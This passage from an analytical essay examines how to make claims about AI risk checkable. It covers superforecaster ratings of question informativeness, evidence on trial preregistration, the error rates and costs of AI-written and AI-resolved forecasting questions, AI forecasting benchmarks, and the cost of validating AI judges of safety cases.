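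Eight superforecasters spent about a minute judging each of the 75 questions, then about 20 minutes on each question in a smaller set. They also rated ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison had a higher value of information than any of the ten popular ones. Among questions due to settle by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative.

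The comparison probably favors the questions from the interviews. The team chose most of those 13 because they had done well in an earlier round, often with the same eight raters, while it chose the platform questions for their popularity. All eight raters were skeptics, who put the risk of extinction at 0.25 percent on average. One high rating could raise a question's score a lot, and every question had at least one rater who would learn little or nothing from it. Still, a ninefold difference suggests that a question's popularity is a poor guide to whether its answer would change people's minds about extinction.

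| Question | Share of the most a rater could learn |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.3% |
| AI stops many people from voting, moving freely or using their money | 3.6% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.7% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved superintelligence alignment (the best popular question) | 0.3% |

The top two questions would make poor early warnings, because they would be settled only after people had been badly hurt. The question about revenue can be settled without anyone getting hurt, and it was about six times as informative as the best popular question.

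Even an informative answer can leave a government unsure what to do. Experts in the study thought extinction was more than twice as likely if a certain kind of AI "warning shot" occurred. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked why, since an alarming incident could also frighten governments into acting. An incident can both indicate danger and prompt caution, so an official can't tell from the forecast which rules would reduce the risk.

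Both studies also rely on people predicting how their own views will change. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking in 2030 whether those views changed as predicted.

### Heart trials before and after registration

Medicine has more experience with committing to claims in advance. Researchers can now be required to publicly register a trial's main outcome beforehand, which stops them from measuring many things and presenting the best result as the one they were looking for.

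Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published from 2000 on. All of the later trials had been registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

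Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than their main outcome. If their researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, nearly half of the trials might have looked successful, close to the 57 percent before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the change. Their later period starts when registration did, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain it. Routine heart care had improved, leaving new treatments less room to help, and the funding institute had become more involved in running the trials. Fewer good drugs may have been in development, although nearly all the treatments had been studied before. Tougher comparisons are an unlikely explanation, because about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods.

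The dates in the paper raise another doubt. Funding for 12 of the 25 later trials began before Congress created the registry in 1997. Registration could have stopped the researchers on those 12 trials from switching outcomes after seeing their results, but it can't have shaped their original plans.

Broader studies find much smaller differences. *Association between trial registration and positive study findings* (Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues, 2017) examined 1,122 trials published in a single month and found positive results in 52 percent of the registered trials and 61 percent of the unregistered ones. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016) found that treatments tended to look more effective in trials that hadn't been registered in advance, but the difference could have been due to chance.

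Registering a study may reduce selective reporting only if the registration is detailed. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) studied randomized trials in 15 leading economics journals and found no evidence that registration alone reduced selective reporting. They did find signs of a reduction when researchers also registered a plan for analyzing the data. OpenAI's goal of building a research intern also lacked detail, since the company announced a date without saying how it would measure success.

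Trustworthy results can be very valuable. The Women's Health Initiative, one of the trials in Kaplan and Irvin's sample, found that a common hormone therapy increased heart disease. Kaplan and Irvin cite an estimate that the trial returned about $140 for every dollar spent on it, but nobody knows how much of that return depended on registration.

### Questions written and settled by AI

The institute's studies took a lot of skilled labor, and AI can now do some of it. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that writes and resolves forecasting questions. Three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro judge the questions, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 is also used for disputed ones. When people checked 100 rulings by hand, four were wrong. The paper estimates an error rate of 4.9 percent, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 9.8 percent.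 It also estimates that about 4 percent of the questions needed to be annulled, compared with about 8 percent at Metaculus.

Some errors came from the wording of the questions the AI wrote, two of which relied on sources that didn't publish the necessary data. The Gemini agents on their own wouldn't have annulled any questions, so they would have answered some that had no answer. The two agents with identical instructions disagreed with each other less often than with the third, whose instructions were different. Adding a different judge therefore gives more protection than adding another copy of the same one.

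A person took 13 minutes on average to settle a question, even with AI help. At $50 an hour, that is about $11, so automation could save at most about $11,000 on 1,000 questions. AI is therefore reducing the cost of a step that was already one of the cheapest in the process. Active Site's biology trial cost $1.9 million, which would pay people to settle about 175,000 questions.

An average error rate of 5 percent could also be a serious problem for rare events. Suppose 1,000 questions each ask about a different accident, and ten of the accidents happen. A judge that is wrong 5 percent of the time would correctly rule "yes" on nine or ten of them, but it would also wrongly rule "yes" on about 50 of the others, so about five in six of its "yes" rulings would be wrong. AI judges may be more accurate than this on accidents, but somebody should test that before a regulator relies on them.

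### AI forecasters

AI can make the forecasts too. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that regularly adds new questions so that models can't have learned the answers in training. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. According to *Foresight Arena* (2026), the best models of 2024 scored about 0.122 when they could see the human crowd's forecasts on market questions, and 0.136 when they couldn't. They did worse than superforecasters, and their better score depended partly on human forecasts.

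Those models are now two years old. In April 2026 the institute's head said that AI could match the best human forecasters in about a year if trends continued, and might soon make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper. Cheaper forecasts would make it practical to consider the answers to several questions together. McCaslin and colleagues had superforecasters consider all 16 combinations of answers to four questions, which was laborious. Ten questions have 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person to consider carefully.

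But accurate forecasts are useful only if they answer useful questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that ForecastBench includes questions about chess players' ratings, and that a Metaculus series for AI forecasters includes ones about podcast rankings. Such questions are convenient for comparing models because they settle quickly and clearly, but their answers wouldn't help an official decide whether to require audits.

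### Checking an AI judge

People can measure how often an AI judge gets forecasting questions wrong because they can eventually look up the answers. Safety cases often have no such answers, so the best available test may be whether the AI agrees with experts about which of two arguments is stronger.

That kind of test would need a lot of expert time. Suppose an AI judge would agree with the experts 58 percent of the time in the long run, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The test would need about 300 pairs of arguments to have an 80 percent chance of telling the judge apart from a guesser. At an hour per pair, one expert would need 300 hours, compared with about 22 hours to check 100 forecasting rulings by hand. Several experts would have to read each pair to find out how often they agree with one another, which would multiply the hours.

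### Which of the five costs fall

AI should greatly reduce the work of defining terms. A model can draft resolution criteria in minutes and look for loopholes. McCaslin and colleagues spent many hours writing and filtering questions, and they suggest using models for this. But faster drafting won't help if a developer doesn't want a pass mark. And somebody who wants a forecast to guide a decision still has to say what answer would change that decision.

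AI will lower the cost of some kinds of evidence more than others. It can run benchmarks and search large collections of records, although the model that METR's investigators used on the Hugging Face transcripts made mistakes they had to watch for. AI can't yet replace the 153 beginners in a laboratory study of what beginners can do with its help. Faster AI progress could raise the total cost, because each new model makes earlier tests less relevant.

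Access will remain difficult for different reasons. An AI reviewer could read a developer's confidential records and report only its conclusions, which might save staff time and keep trade secrets from human outsiders. But the developer would still have to agree to the review and provide complete records. Outsiders would also have to trust the reviewer, which might be the developer's own model or a rival's.

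How much AI saves on judging claims depends on the question. AI can cheaply judge whether a company published a number by a certain date, and people can check the disputed cases and a random sample of the rest. Someone deciding whether a safety case justifies releasing a model will probably still need human experts, if only to check the AI's judgment.

Developers will probably face a growing risk of being shown wrong. The Information needed only a chatbot to give Amodei's forecast about code an F, and anyone can now grade every dated promise a company has made in the same way. Vague promises are much harder to grade, so easier checking gives developers another reason to avoid precise ones.
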